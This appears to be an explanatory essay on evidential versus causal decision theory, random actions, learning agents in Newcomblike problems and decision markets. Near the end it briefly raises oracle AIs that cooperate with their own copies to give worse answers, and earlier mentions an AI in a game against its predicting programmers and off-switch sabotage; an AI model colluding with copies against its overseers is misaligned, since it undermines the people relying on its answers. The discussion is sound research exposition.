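Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is still sensible if the other player isn't an exact copy but makes the same choice 90% of the time. Conditioning then gives an expected payoff of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. They suggest that an AI could be in such a game with its own programmers, who know how it works and can often predict what it will do.

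### Actions that an agent never takes

If an agent using evidential decision theory is certain not to take an action, conditioning on that action means dividing by zero. Having the agent sometimes act at random helps to avoid this practical problem.

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is certain that it will take the $5. Its estimate of what it would get by taking the $10 could then be anything. If the estimate is below $5, the agent takes the $5, which confirms its belief about itself. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that this mistake is very unstable, because the estimate becomes correct as soon as the agent has any chance of taking the $10. *CDT=EDT=UDT* notes that its author's earlier arguments that evidential and causal decision theory agree all seem to assume that every action has a non-zero probability.

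Conditioning on an action can give a bad counterfactual even when the action has non-zero probability, because the result depends on why the agent might take it. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent almost always takes a poor action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If the agent conditions on taking the best action, it infers that it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to have itself reset. This makes the best action look expensive, so the agent may reject it.

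If a device sometimes chooses the agent's action at random, an unusual action no longer has to mean that the agent is damaged. Suppose cosmic rays cause the best action once in a billion decisions and the device picks it once in a million. The chance of damage given that action then falls from 100% to about 0.1%, and the agent can exclude damage almost entirely by conditioning on the device having made the choice. But the device has to pick the action more often than faults cause it, or the action will still suggest damage. For the same reason, if an off-switch very rarely fails by chance, a failure suggests sabotage.

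### What a learning agent finds out

Many AI systems already take random actions to learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In value-based methods, the agent estimates how much reward each action brings. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks another at random.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when people or other machines can predict their policy. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking only the opaque box brings a reward of 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both boxes brings 15 or 5 in the same two cases.

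The average reward is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But suppose a learning agent starts with this policy. The opaque box is nearly always full, so the agent gets 15 whenever it tries taking both boxes, and it starts to do so more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, and eventually the agent takes both boxes every time and gets 5. Trying one box now brings 0, so the agent keeps taking both.

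Each experiment acts like the random device in Newcomb's problem, because a single unusual action doesn't change the policy that the predictor has already taken into account. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a value-based agent keeps exploring, learns accurate estimates and settles on a policy, then every action it takes under that policy must be the best one available, given that it follows the policy. Philosophers call such a policy "ratifiable". In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

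An agent that stops exploring early can settle on one box because it never finds out that taking both would bring 15. The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. If the predictor forecasts the action itself, and the agent can't make its choice unpredictable by randomising, the agent usually finds the box full when it tries taking one box. This makes the problem an ordinary learning task, and agents can learn to take one box.

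A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but some agents can't reach one. In another example, a person must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in one of them after predicting the person's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the city it currently rates higher never does this, so it never settles. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still brings half the usual reward, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found the best mixture, choosing Aleppo two-thirds of the time.

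Bell and colleagues give a more realistic example with self-driving cars. A company lets each car choose at random every morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they behave the same way around both. In the trial, careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys, so the company releases a fleet of careful cars. Other drivers then learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

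The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for one unannounced day, but the company needed to know the effect of having cars that everyone knows are careful. It could measure that by assigning careful cars to whole cities at random and leaving them there until people noticed.

### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. Futarchy is a proposal to use such markets to make decisions. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a company's board deciding whether to fire its chief executive. The board opens two markets on the future share price, one that refunds all bets unless the executive is fired and another that refunds all bets unless the executive stays, and then compares the two prices.

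*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* argues that prices in these markets are conditional probabilities, not causal effects. In its example, an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a law would raise that chance by either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and will pass the law only if the effect is 5 points. Passing the law regardless of the study would make the event 9% likely on average. But traders know that if the law passes, the study must have found the larger effect, so the conditional market should give 10%.

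*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes a solution much like Armstrong's method. With a probability of 99.9%, the organiser refunds all the bets and uses the market prices to make whatever decision seems best. Otherwise, the organiser picks an option at random and the bets stand. Traders can make or lose money only in the random cases, so their prices should estimate the effect of the decision itself. An obviously terrible option can have a smaller chance of being picked, as long as the prices don't influence the draw.

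Few traders will spend an hour studying a market that has a 99.9% chance of refunding them. One solution in the post is to raise the stakes a thousandfold. An organiser who wanted to spend $10,000 on attracting traders would offer $10 million, which would be returned if the market were refunded, and could insure against having to pay it. Alternatively, someone could run a thousand markets at once and refund all but one, so that traders could use the same money in all of them.

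The scheme works only for choices that somebody can randomise. One commenter wanted to know the chance that Apple would win a lawsuit if it sued him, but he couldn't make Apple decide at random whether to sue. Another wanted to know what would happen if he wrote the highest-rated Narnia fan fiction. He could randomise whether to try, but not whether he succeeded, and a world in which he succeeded might differ in other ways.

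Randomness also helps to keep forecasters honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money by correcting A's figure, but only if the manager hires A, because nobody can check a forecast about a developer who wasn't hired. So the expert dishonestly pushes B's figure below 70% and profits when the manager hires A.

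Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving every candidate some chance of being hired and dividing the expert's score by that chance. If the manager hires A with probability d, the expected score from the forecast about A is

d × (score / d) = score,

so the expert gains nothing by changing d. They prove that a market can reward honesty in this strict sense if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about an option that will never be chosen expect the same scores for any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer the truth.

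The rarer the random choice, the more the organiser might have to pay. If the manager hires A only 1% of the time, the score for A is multiplied by 100, and the possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Honest forecasts can still be evidential. If the manager has private information about the developers, an honest expert will take account of what the decision reveals. Estimating causal effects requires choosing at random and counting only the forecasts about the random cases.

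### Conditioning on the agent's own reasons

A single agent may need less randomness than a market, because it knows more about why it acts. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 1 to you and cancer is worth −10. You think your chance of cancer is 80% if you smoke and 20% if you don't. Conditioning on your choice gives an expected value of −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, so an evidential agent that reasons this way doesn't smoke, even though smoking is harmless.

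If a coin decided whether you smoked, your chance of cancer would be the same either way, and smoking would be better by exactly 1. Many defenders of evidential decision theory think you can get the same result without a coin. If the gene affects your choice only through a craving, and you already know whether you have the craving, your choice is no further evidence about the gene.

In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Christiano develops this into a general argument that evidential and causal decision theory usually agree. They agree if the agent's beliefs satisfy the independences that its causal diagram implies, and if the agent conditions on both its decision and the inputs it received before deciding. The inputs then account for everything that could have influenced both the decision and the outcome. An evidential agent can therefore use a causal diagram as a summary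 of its ordinary probabilities, without any further view about what causes are.

Commenters objected that an agent may not have access to all the inputs to its own decision; a person might not notice a faint craving, for example. Another difficulty is that once all the inputs are fixed, a deterministic agent has only one possible action, so conditioning on any other action is undefined. One commenter suggested adding random noise to the agent's actions and then reducing it towards zero, which brings back a random device, at least in the calculations.

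In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues that conditioning on common causes can't always reproduce causal reasoning. His examples are ordinary situations, without predictors or genes, in which the best act won't influence the outcome the agent wants. According to Vassend, evidential decision theory implies that such an act is never best, even if the agent conditions on every common cause, whereas causal decision theory can explain why it is best in these cases.

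A defender could reply that the theory only requires an agent to use conditional probabilities, however the agent arrives at them. Vassend answers that without any restriction on how the agent does this, the theories no longer differ. He also thinks a theory of rational choice should give the right reasons for an action, and that people often lack precise probabilities and have to rely on such reasons. His argument is less of a problem for an agent with a real random device, because the device breaks the links between an action and its usual causes, so nobody has to identify those causes and condition on them.

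### Is agreement with causal decision theory a fault?

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for over 50 years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with £1,000,000. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are also richer than those who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Similarly, they argue, the demon offered the people it predicted would take one box a choice between £1,000,000 and £1,001,000, and offered the others a choice between nothing and £1,000.

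They also imagine a friend who can see inside the blue box and wants you to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise you to take both boxes, whatever is inside. An evidential agent would pay the demon £100,000 not to reveal the contents, because if it saw them, it would take both boxes, and the demon would probably have predicted that and left the blue box empty.

Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory but other examples support evidential decision theory, and he proposes an account that uses each theory where it fits.

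Soares and Fallenstein consider both theories inadequate for a highly capable AI, and use two kinds of blackmail to show why. In one, a researcher who can perfectly predict an AI investor finds out whether a company is about to have a scandal. The scandal has a 0.4% chance of happening and would cost the AI $150 million. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. The AI knows this rule. An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that always refuses. A random device at the moment of payment gives the right answer, because a coin toss provides no evidence about the scandal.

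In the other case, the researcher can release a virus that will cost the AI at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will do this only if the AI is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper whether the AI or a coin makes the choice, so a causal agent pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, but would not have released it if the agent reliably refused to pay.

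The random event could instead come earlier. Suppose a designer picks an AI's program at random before the demon, the researcher or anyone else examines it, and before anyone copies it. Conditioning on the program then includes the effects of other people's predictions:

| Problem | Random choice when the AI acts | Random choice of program beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
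| Game against a copy | Defect | Cooperate |
| Message about a scandal | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |
| Threat of a virus | Pay | Refuse to pay |

The right-hand column gives the better average result in every row. Bell and colleagues note that learning methods that assign values to whole policies, instead of single actions, usually do find the best policy in such problems. But a designer can learn much less from random programs than from random actions. An agent can take thousands of random actions a day, whereas testing random programs requires releasing many different AIs and waiting for other people to learn how each behaves.

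Designers may also prefer an AI that doesn't cooperate with its copies. An oracle that treats its copies' answers as fixed has no reason to join them in giving worse answers, the danger Rubi and Johannes described. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if somebody can reprogram an agent after it has been copied but before it plays, the agent does better with a program that defects. A designer who writes the program before the copying and cares about the copies' total payoff would choose cooperation in the game, but might not want a group of oracles to cooperate.
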